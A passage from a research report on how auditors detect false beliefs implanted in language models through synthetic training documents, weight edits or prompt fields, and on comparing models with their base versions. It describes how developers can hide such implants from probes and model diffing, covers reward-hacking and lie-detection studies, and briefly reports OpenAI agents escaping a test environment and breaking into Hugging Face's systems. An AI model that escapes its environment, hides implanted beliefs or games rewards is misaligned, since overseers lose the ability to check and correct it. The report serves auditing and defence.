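Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. The plan in step 2 can turn a few facts into thousands of documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) started from 11 key facts and generated 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and between one and ten documents per idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and at least as many documents.

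Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what made the training work. The realism of the documents and the fame of the people and institutions they quoted mattered little. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents mattered more. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim in other contexts.

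This last result suggests that a model might use a false figure differently depending on whether it came from the dam builder's press release or a deliberate campaign. Ten thousand reprints of the press release resemble the paraphrases, so a model that learned the figure 12 from them might repeat it without using it consistently elsewhere, while a model trained on invented memoirs, engineering papers and insurance reports might use it everywhere. Nobody has tested this comparison, and a widely believed error could also appear in varied documents.

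Starting every synthetic document with a warning that it was meant to make models believe something false weakened their belief in only the most absurd claims. A developer could therefore implant a falsehood by accident, for example by training a model on clearly labelled hoaxes.

### How firmly the models held the claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by plausibility, partly according to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. They compared training on the documents with two methods that take less compute. One was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, as ROME did to insert the false claim that Yuri Gagarin went to the moon.

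The table summarises how the claims fared after document training. The last column comes from a separate experiment on a smaller model.

| Class of claim | Number | Example | Under challenge | Ordinary truth probe | Probe trained to find inserted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gives way | Less often fooled | Finds them |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane to seal its own cracks | Mostly holds | Usually reads them as true | Finds them |
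| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly holds | Usually reads them as true | Misses three of five |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Mostly holds | Usually reads them as true | Misses all |

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on a false claim but didn't ask about it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each reply fit the false account or the true one. Both the system prompt and the documents usually led the model to reason from the false claim, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

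Prompting and document training gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue with it for four turns. A model that had only read the claim in its system prompt often gave it up, while one trained on documents usually defended it with details from the invented world. The model that had learned about the Kansas vote explained away every objection with made-up details about turnout in rural counties.

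Longer reasoning did not help models reject the false claims either. Qwen3-32B, trained on the cake documents, still mentioned the true figure of 350°F as common advice in its reasoning, but treated it as a mistake and settled on 450°F. In the reasoning that Slocum and colleagues examined, models switched between the true and false accounts at most 10% of the time. The inserted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

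Two comparisons an auditor could make without the weights are unreliable here. Although all the documents were in English, the models gave the false account equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so translating the question is unlikely to elicit the true one. Showing the model a web search result with the true account changed many answers. But a false search result changed the answers of the original model, which had not been trained on the documents, about as much, so a model that changes its answer after reading a source may only be deferring to the source.

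*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that passing these tests means the old belief has gone. The study concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate it with bad conduct. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable and useful. The model then approved of it when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates.

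They next trained the model to reward hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. If the model had come to see reward hacking as acceptable, its wider misbehaviour should have stayed low, as it did when a prompt during training said that hacking was allowed. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views steered the model as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one.

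Their case concerns an attitude, and a belief about a fact, such as a death toll, may behave differently. Still, it suggests that a model's answers can reflect an implanted belief while an older one still affects how the model learns. An auditor might find the older belief by training the model further, though nobody has shown how to do this for a single fact.

### Why probes miss the most plausible claims

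A truth probe trained on general true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. It also misclassified claims that appeared only in a system prompt, even though the model readily abandoned them when challenged. The probe's output is therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a claim.

Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that would separate inserted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They inserted 20 false claims and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics about which they had inserted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. Without the inserted truths, the probe could have succeeded just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

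These probes detected most of the inserted falsehoods but missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. An understated death toll of 12 for the Velmora dam would belong with the plausible claims about earlier events, since it contradicts the historical record but not common sense.

An outside auditor would also struggle to build such a probe, because it needs many statements already labelled as inserted falsehoods in the model under test. The researchers had these because they had inserted the falsehoods themselves, but an auditor who suspects one figure does not. Labelling 12 as false and fitting a probe to that label would prove nothing, as Frank's experiment with shuffled labels showed.

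An auditor with access to the model's weights could insert 20 falsehoods of their own and train a probe on those. But all the claims in the experiment came from the same document-writing process. A probe trained on the auditor's falsehoods would detect the developer's only if both sets of documents had left similar traces in the model.

Here too, the innocent cases were true statements, so the results give no false-positive rate for honest errors. A difference in activations also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied on signals for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also on signals for things being normal or expected. The probe may have picked up on words of surprise, which were far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

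### Edited weights keep the old fact

Direct edits to the weights are easier to expose. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and a related method, MEMIT, in three models. They trained a single mask to undo many edits at once by setting some of the weights in the edited layer to zero, usually less than 10% of them. The same mask also reversed between 68% and 82% of edits it had not been trained on, making the original answer more probable than the new one.

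A single mask brought back many different original facts, which could not have happened if each edit had overwritten its fact. Holmov and colleagues found that the edit sends an exaggerated signal to later layers, which then attend to it too strongly and fail to retrieve the original fact. In this report's terms, the edit suppresses knowledge without implanting a belief, which may also explain why AlphaEdit did so badly on the generality tests. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the average probability of the answer from 0.045 to 0.87, so an auditor might notice the model's excessive confidence, although the increase in Llama 3.2 was far smaller.

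An auditor may not need to change the weights to recover what a model said before it was edited. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 artificial input vectors that made edited models return to their earlier answers. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix worked for 80% of the edited facts it had not been trained on. A version made of ordinary text, which could be typed into a chat window, worked for 49%.

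Training the prefix required 1,000 edited facts with known originals, and the better version also needed the model from before the edits. An auditor who has that earlier model can ask it for the death toll directly. The text version might be more useful if a prefix learned on the auditor's own edits also worked on the developer's. Recovering an answer this way would still not prove that anyone had edited the fact, because a learned prefix also improved recall in unedited models, by 54% relative to ordinary questioning. Neither study tested facts implanted with synthetic documents.

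### A belief supplied through the prompt

A developer can also train a model to believe whatever one part of its prompt contains. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different false facts. Before each document, they placed the corresponding fact in a marked field of the system prompt. They then put new facts in the field and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source.

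The original model did so 9% of the time on simple questions. After training on 100 facts, the rate on new facts was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. The trained model also invented supporting details and sometimes dismissed the true account as outdated.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "incorrect", which appeared often when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but rarely in the trained model. These words were also rare when a model processed a false fact implanted by ordinary document training, so the lens would miss that kind of implanted belief as well.

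The belief from the prompt was less stable. When a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the claim, the model abandoned it more often than models trained on documents about that one claim did. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt made it abandon the claim less often, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training may have taught the model to hide the belief's source without strengthening the belief.

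This method makes a run-time instruction harder to tell apart from an implanted belief. An operator could put the figure 12 in the marked field, and the model would appear to believe it when an auditor used the chat window. The weights would contain no falsehood about Velmora, only a general tendency to accept what the field contains. An auditor who can run the model without the operator's prompt should get the original answer, because the researchers chose training settings that left beliefs unchanged when the field was absent. They regard the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for models in public use.

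### What can still give an implanted belief away

**Contradictions with basic knowledge.** The model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. Asking a model to criticise its own false answer worked better when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. But asking for criticism helped mainly with egregious claims, and a developer who wants to mislead people will usually choose a plausible one.

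Most of the egregious claims also failed when Slocum and colleagues showed the model full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely. An auditor could do the same with two accounts of the Velmora disaster, but would have to supply the figure 340. The model's preference would then show which account it rated more likely, not whether it already knew the figure.

Inconsistent reasoning can reveal an inserted falsehood. A developer who trains a model to understate a flood's death toll also has to understate the flood's other effects to keep the account consistent. The auditor can ask the model how many houses the flood destroyed, how many children the village school lost, and how large the relief fund was. If the model gives a death toll of 12 but its other answers imply several hundred deaths, it was trained on two sets of texts that disagree.

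The contradiction doesn't show who wrote either set, because the builder's press release and the later reporting could produce it even if the developer did nothing. Asking the same questions about disasters that other builders understated would again help identify copying. Consistency doesn't rule out an inserted falsehood either, because varied synthetic documents are effective at spreading a claim into related subjects.

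**Traces of synthetic text.** The simplest method Slocum and colleagues found was to ask a model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. Models often responded with the implanted claim, probably because the synthetic documents so often described it as surprising. This could help an auditor who doesn't yet know which subject to suspect. However, the auditor must compare the answers with those of models that nobody has tampered with, and a developer can defeat the method by making sure the documents don't describe the claim as surprising.

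An implanted claim may also turn up in responses that don't call for it. One model had learned a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, an ALS drug. When asked to help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it wrote a scene about Relyvrio's trial results. The tag and the added web pages in step 4 made this less common but did not eliminate it.

Document training can also make a model worse in general at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and measured the probability of each answer. The original model separated real names from invented ones, such as the Ondari River, much better than models trained on documents about a single false fact. An auditor could run this test without knowing which claim the developer had inserted, but the result would be hard to interpret without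 a similar model that had not been trained on such documents.

None of these traces is specific to falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues used the same kind of documents to insert true facts and falsehoods. When asked to name something true they had recently learned, the models mentioned the implanted falsehoods about as often as when asked for something false. Developers can have honest reasons for training on machine-written text, so a trace may lead an auditor to a subject without showing that anyone meant to mislead.

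If an auditor has the model from both before and after training, traces can also appear in the difference between the two versions' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer synthetic documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, made these traces fainter. Both measures also affected how strongly the model treated the false claim as true, so a developer who uses them to hide the training may instil the falsehood less firmly.

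## Comparing a model with its base model and earlier versions

An implanted belief and a copied falsehood look alike in almost every test of the released model alone, but an auditor can often tell them apart by also testing the base model. Suppose the base model puts the Velmora toll at 340 and the released model puts it at 12. If the auditor ran both from downloaded weights, with no system prompt or filter, something in post-training changed the answer.

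### Questioning a base model

A base model continues documents, so its answer depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. If the prompt looks like the start of the builder's press release, a good base model should give the toll as 12, as the release would, even if it has learned that the true toll was 340.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) adapted its prompts to compare Llama-3.1-8B with its assistant version. The experiment added someone's wrong opinion to a question. For the base model, the researchers replaced the chat format with plain text to complete. They also dropped the phrase "I believe the answer is", because a model learns only in post-training that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. They found that post-training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged but strengthened the parts of the network that carry a stated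 opinion. A prompt that hints at an answer could therefore make two versions disagree even if they have learned the same facts.

An auditor could question both versions as follows:

1. Write each question as an unfinished sentence from a reference work, such as "The number of people killed when the Velmora dam failed in 1994 was". The sentence shouldn't mention the builder or the inquiry.
2. Put a few completed sentences about unrelated disasters in front of it, so that the model continues with a number. Their tolls should range from a handful to thousands, to avoid suggesting a size.
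3. Vary the wording and sample many continuations, or read off the probabilities of 340 and 12 directly.
4. Give the released model the same unfinished sentences, and also ask it the questions in ordinary chat.

The last step separates the effect of the format from that of the training. If the released model completes the sentence with 340 but answers 12 in chat, it still holds the true figure. If it gives 12 in both formats, the base model's completion of the same sentence shows whether post-training changed the figure.

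### A worked comparison

A single changed answer could be an accident of training, so the auditor needs many questions and a control group. Suppose that before seeing either version's answers, the auditor writes 100 questions about the investor's dams and 100 about similar dams by other builders. The table shows how often each version gives the true answer.

| Questions | Base model | Released model | Change in points |
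|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's dams | 70% | 10% | −60 |
| Matched dams | 68% | 72% | +4 |

Economists call the next step difference-in-differences:

topic-specific change = (10 − 70) − (72 − 68) = −64 percentage points

The matched dams give an estimate of how post-training affects answers to questions of this kind in general. It improved those answers slightly, so the rate for the investor's dams should have risen to about 74%, but it fell to 10%. With 100 questions in each group, the standard error is about 8.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

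Post-training therefore seems to have reduced true answers about the investor's dams in particular. The calculation doesn't show whether the released model still holds the true figures, which has to be investigated with elicitation and probes. It also depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without special treatment, which could be false for several ordinary reasons.

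One possible explanation is forgetting, since further training can weaken facts that a model holds loosely. Two groups of questions with similar average accuracy may differ in how firmly the model holds the answers. A rate of 70% could mean that the base model always gets the same 70% of the questions right, or that it gets each question right 70% of the time. The auditor should therefore match individual questions by the probability that the base model gives to the correct answer. The direction of the errors also helps, because forgetting should make some figures too high and others too low, while training on the builder's behalf should make them too low.

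Added caution could also explain a difference between a model and its base model. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) identified five features, or internal patterns that respond to a recognisable kind of text, with political content. They were sometimes active in a base model but were zero in its assistant version on all 84 test prompts. They disappeared as part of a much broader change, since only 244 different features were active in the assistant version on those prompts, compared with 706 in the base model. The zeros are therefore not enough by themselves to show that political content was targeted for suppression.

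Post-training can also shift a model's answers on a subject without making it say less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and assistant versions from three model families with respondents to American election surveys. The base models were mostly near the political centre, but all three assistant versions were close to strong Democrats. This shift doesn't show that any developer inserted a falsehood.

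In the dam example, added caution about litigious companies could make the released model decline to answer. Base models rarely refuse, so every refusal would lower the true-answer rate and look like part of the 64-point drop. The auditor should count refusals and false figures separately.

A poor choice of controls could also produce the drop. The matched disasters might be famous ones that appeared in a quiz the developer used for fine-tuning, or the investor's dams might all be in a country that the fine-tuning data barely covered. A second control group, chosen differently, would test this. If the result shrinks from −64 to −20, the first group was a bad match.

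How the auditor picks the suspect questions matters as much. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and put them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. R1 probably does censor more, but the size of the gap means little because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored. Prompts that V3 censored might have made R1 look like the more open model. An auditor who picks questions because the released model answered them falsely makes the same mistake, and needs new questions on the same subject.

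### Finding the subject of the training

Comparing answers works only if the auditor already suspects a subject. A comparison of the two versions' internal activity may reveal one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, showed that this can work even on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference for each of the first five tokens:

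δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the list of activations at the middle layer. They then translated δ into the words it makes more likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced a heading about a cake-baking method.

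To measure how much this reveals, Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions. They tested 33 model organisms, 20 of which had implanted false facts. GPT-5 identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms with the activation results, and for 39% without them, even with 50 prompts. It worked out most of the specific details for 30% with the results and 1% without them.

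An outside auditor will often have the base model but not the version from just before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues therefore compared some fine-tuned models with their true base models, so δ also contained all the effects of ordinary assistant training. GPT-5 did about as well as before.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. Every document in the training set was about baking, so the model learned to predict baking-related text everywhere. When the researchers removed the effect of δ, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

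Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents substantially reduced the trace. With 40,000 ordinary texts, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject. In the smallest Llama model, 4,000 texts removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models.

This is a serious weakness, because Slocum and colleagues' recipe for implanting beliefs already includes one web page for every synthetic document. A developer who followed it would probably hide the trace without trying to. Minder and colleagues also found that ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A falsehood in a large and varied post-training set might therefore go unnoticed.

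### Newer comparison methods

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a signal that survives mixing better. They compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For each token v, they compute

Δ(v) = logit of v after fine-tuning − logit of v before

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 unrelated texts, list the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears on these lists. The word "cake" may rise slightly in a sentence about tax law, though not enough for the model to write it there. If this happens thousands of times, "cake" ends up near the top of the count.

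This method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with two ordinary texts for every synthetic document. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One pass over the texts found words connected to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" was near the top, and one claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

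Colour words came up with Spanish and multilingual texts, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. An auditor should therefore use text in every language in which the model gives the suspicious answer. The two versions must also split text into the same tokens, and the auditor needs the full logits, which a chat window doesn't show.

If words such as "dam", "spillway" and "casualties" ranked highest for the Velmora model, the auditor would have good reason to think that someone had trained it on dam disasters, but the same list could come from training on accurate engineering reports. An auditor can use these methods to choose which questions to ask the model, but still needs to compare its answers with the base model's.

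Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the general effects of post-training before looking for special ones. They take a public model as a reference and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, summed over the layers

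Like the matched dams in the worked example, the everyday prompts account for changes that affect everything. Prompts close to a hidden behaviour also score highly, so the auditor doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one test, the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 still differed on subjects sensitive in China, while a pair of Llama 2 models did not. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference alone can't show that anyone installed it deliberately.

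It is hard to say which of these methods is best because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, their published scores measure different things. Watch the Weights, a method that looks for the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer, is scored by how many suspicious inputs it catches at a fixed false-positive rate. The activation-difference method is scored by grading a written description of the whole model.

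More elaborate tools have not clearly done better than simpler ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary of features for two models. It isolated the features behind the trained behaviour in ten model organisms, including some with implanted facts, but only matched methods that work without such a dictionary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model describing the differences between two models' outputs did about as well as a feature-based method. An auditor with limited resources could reasonably start by comparing logits and plain outputs.

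### Detecting a direct edit

An auditor who has the original model's weights can recognise an edit made with ROME, as in PoisonGPT, by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes far more weights than ROME does.

Detecting edits is harder without the original model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on models' internal states and output probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. The classifiers worked reliably on two models and four editing methods, even with little training data. But they classify one fact at a time, so the auditor must already suspect the fact that was edited, and the paper leaves open how to tell whether a model has been edited at all.

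*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that use only the changed weights. The first inferred the inserted answer with up to 99% accuracy, without knowing the question it belonged to. Applied to PoisonGPT, a method like this might return "Yuri Gagarin" to someone who had never thought to ask about the moon. The second reversed up to 94% of edits without any information about them, and could also help distinguish edited from unedited weights.

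Evidence of an edit would be more useful to an auditor than most other results in this field, because using ROME to change a single fact is deliberate, whereas a model can copy a falsehood during pretraining without anyone intending it. The editor may still have meant to correct an error or update an old figure, so the auditor would also need to know whether the inserted answer was false and whether the editor knew it. Finding no edit is much less informative, because a developer can implant the same falsehood by training the model on documents, and these detectors aren't built to find that.

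### Three generations of Qwen

Auditors can also compare released versions with each other. Frank, whose probes and ablations were discussed earlier, asked models from three generations of Alibaba's Qwen family 16 pointed questions about China, in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average steering score |
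|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank describes refusals as falling from 25% to 0% across three generations while steering rose to the maximum. Refusals rose from about 6% in the first generation to 25% in the second, then fell to 0% in the third. Every model scored about 1 on questions about comparable Western events, such as the Kent State shootings as a counterpart to Tiananmen, so the models weren't simply deferential to governments.

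The trend is based on very few answers, and Frank calls it suggestive. In a related test, Gemini also flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. Human raters had already classified 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda, so steering could not have increased much from there. Still, an auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that Qwen3.5 was the most open of the three generations.

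Comparing a model with an earlier generation is a weaker test than comparing it with its own base model. Qwen3.5 differs from Qwen3 in its pretraining data, size and post-training, and any of these could have changed its answers. Repeating Frank's questions on the base and assistant versions of each generation would show how much of the steering came from post-training.

### R1 1776 and the censorship that remained

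In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship. The retraining data covered 300 topics that the Chinese state censors, according to China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025). Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and language models looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity calls the result "uncensored" and reports that R1 1776 reasons as well as the original.

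China Media Project tried Perplexity's free version in early March and found more nuanced answers to most sensitive questions in English, but the answers in Chinese had hardly changed. R1 1776 still described Taiwan as part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang.

Rounding a model's weights to save memory can also change which topics it refuses. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) got models to list forbidden topics by writing the first words of their replies, then tested whether the models refused each topic. They ran the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 at full precision and with its weights rounded to 8 bits. The rounded model refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision model answered, and the effect appeared in both English and Chinese.

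A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the rounded one to customers. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April. China Media Project ran its tests before then, so rounding may explain some of what it found, but it doesn't obviously explain why Chinese answers improved less than English ones.

Nobody had trained the rounded copy to refuse. Most likely, Perplexity's retraining had hidden the old behaviour without removing it, and small changes to the weights were enough to bring it back. An auditor comparing two versions should therefore run both at the same precision, because rounding could otherwise produce a topic-specific difference that looks like an effect of training. Rager and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish refusals that a developer intended from unintended ones.

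R1 1776's answers also can't show what the original R1 had learned. If Perplexity's data contained true answers about Xinjiang, R1 1776 could have learned them during retraining. Testing it on censored topics outside the 300 would be more informative.

### When the base model doesn't help

Many developers don't publish their base models, so an outside auditor may have to ask the company for access. The auditor could instead compare the model with another company's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced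 a more truthful answer. Llama had a corresponding feature for American exceptionalism.

The feature for agreement with the Party appeared in all five training runs, but most of the features the method assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say whether deliberate training or ordinary training data produced the features they found. Two companies' models differ in their pretraining data as well as their post-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two, as comparing a model with its base model can.

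Even a published base model may already have been trained on falsehoods, because the developer decides which checkpoint to call the base model and could add synthetic documents before that point. Waight and colleagues changed Llama 2's answers about China by continuing its pretraining on state-scripted news. If a developer did the same before publishing its base model, the base and assistant versions would give similar answers, and the difference-in-differences would be close to zero.

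## Developers' records, auditors' access and how to combine the tests

When a developer has put a falsehood into the pretraining text, the training data is the best remaining evidence. An auditor also needs the developer's records to find out what the people who trained the model wanted. To call the Velmora answer a trained falsehood, the auditor has to show that someone chose the figure 12 knowing it was wrong, and that training caused the model to give it.

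### What each record could prove

Besides training data and system prompts, three kinds of document shape a model's answers. Raters follow written instructions when they compare candidate answers during post-training. A behaviour specification describes how the developer wants the model to act. Reward criteria are the rules a program uses to score answers during training.

| Record | What it could prove about the answer 12 | What it would leave open |
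|---|---|---|
| Training data and its provenance | The developer ordered 600 dialogues that give 12 | Whether the person who ordered them knew the true toll |
| Instructions to raters | Raters had to prefer answers that gave 12 | Whether they did so, and whether the writer knew better |
| Behaviour specification | The developer wanted companies' own figures used for disasters | Whether anyone trained the model to follow it |
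| Reward criteria | Training rewarded 12 and penalised 340 | Whether the writer trusted the builder's figure |
| Version history | Who added the material, and when | Why, unless a linked message gives a reason |
| System prompts | An operator told the model to answer 12 | What the model learned in training |

Reward criteria link a person's choice to the model more directly than the other records do, because the scoring program applies them to every answer in the run. A behaviour specification is usually too general to be strong evidence that anyone intended a particular falsehood. For example, an instruction to be careful about accusing companies could make a model understate the death toll of a dam failure, even if the person who wrote it never thought about dams.

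Proof that someone knew the answer 12 was false will usually come from other things that person had read or written. An order not to mention the official inquiry is stronger evidence of that knowledge than an order to answer 12, because someone who had never heard of the inquiry would have no reason to forbid mentioning it.

Finding no such document proves little, because the developer chooses what to hand over and a manager can give an instruction by telephone. The auditor can at least check whether the training data are complete. If the training logs list 2.4 million examples and the developer supplies 2.3 million, the auditor should ask for the other 100,000.

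Public documents rarely contain this much detail. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. For its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI had listed public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Both the developer that bought the newspaper archive without reading it and the one that chose it for its false figure could accurately publish such a list.

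### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Evidence about one copy of a model may not apply to the copy that customers use. Perplexity, for example, evaluated R1 1776 at full precision but served a lower-precision version that refused more topics.

Inside a company, an auditor can use cryptographic hashes to check whether the files on the company's servers contain the same weights as the files the auditor studied. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so matching hashes mean the weights are the same. System prompts and filters are separate from those files, so the auditor has to check them too.

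An outside auditor who has downloaded the weights can check whether the company's service uses the same model by running them and comparing the next-word probabilities. Hardware differences cause small discrepancies, so the auditor should first measure how large these are between two copies known to be identical. The auditor should also use ordinary customer accounts, because a company could give a known auditor a different model.

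Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor can detect a related trick, in which a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They used 1,500 small classifiers that turn five numbers into a yes or no. A probe given only the yes or no had an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries the auditor made. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last layer of activations by another 0.06, and the first layer by 0.05.

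A chatbot's reply contains far more information than a yes or no, so auditors of chatbots may do better. But a plausible reply doesn't prove which model produced it.

### How much access helps to detect lies

Goyal and colleagues also measured how access affects lie detection, using four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. They used conversations from *Liars' Bench* in which the user asks whether a statement is true and the system prompt instructs the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise classifies correctly.

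There were about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 conversations for each model. The researchers reserved 30% of the statements for testing and trained probes on the rest, without showing them the system prompt. They varied three resources:

- **Access** had eight levels. The first was the text of the reply, and the second added a summary of its words' probabilities. The other six added activations from one layer at a time, starting near the output.
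- **Data** ranged from 100 to 3,000 conversations.
- **Compute** meant the size of the probe, from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

Adding activations from one layer made the largest difference, raising the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no activations, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access to activations also depended on the model, since the text alone gave 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma.

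These results did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on three new ones. One of the three was the kind of multiple-choice test described earlier, in which a model changes its answer after the user announces a harmful purpose. It is the closest of the three to a trained falsehood, because the model misstates a fact without being told to lie. On this test, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as guessing.

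Faulty labels may explain some of that failure, since Cooney and colleagues found many doubtful answer keys in a test of this kind. But training on more conversations usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new lies, and access to activations did the same for the multiple-choice lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive.

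An auditor who doesn't know how a developer trained a falsehood in would therefore gain less from a second layer of activations than from the training data. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes. Their access could be limited even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions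 and could not query the main model involved.

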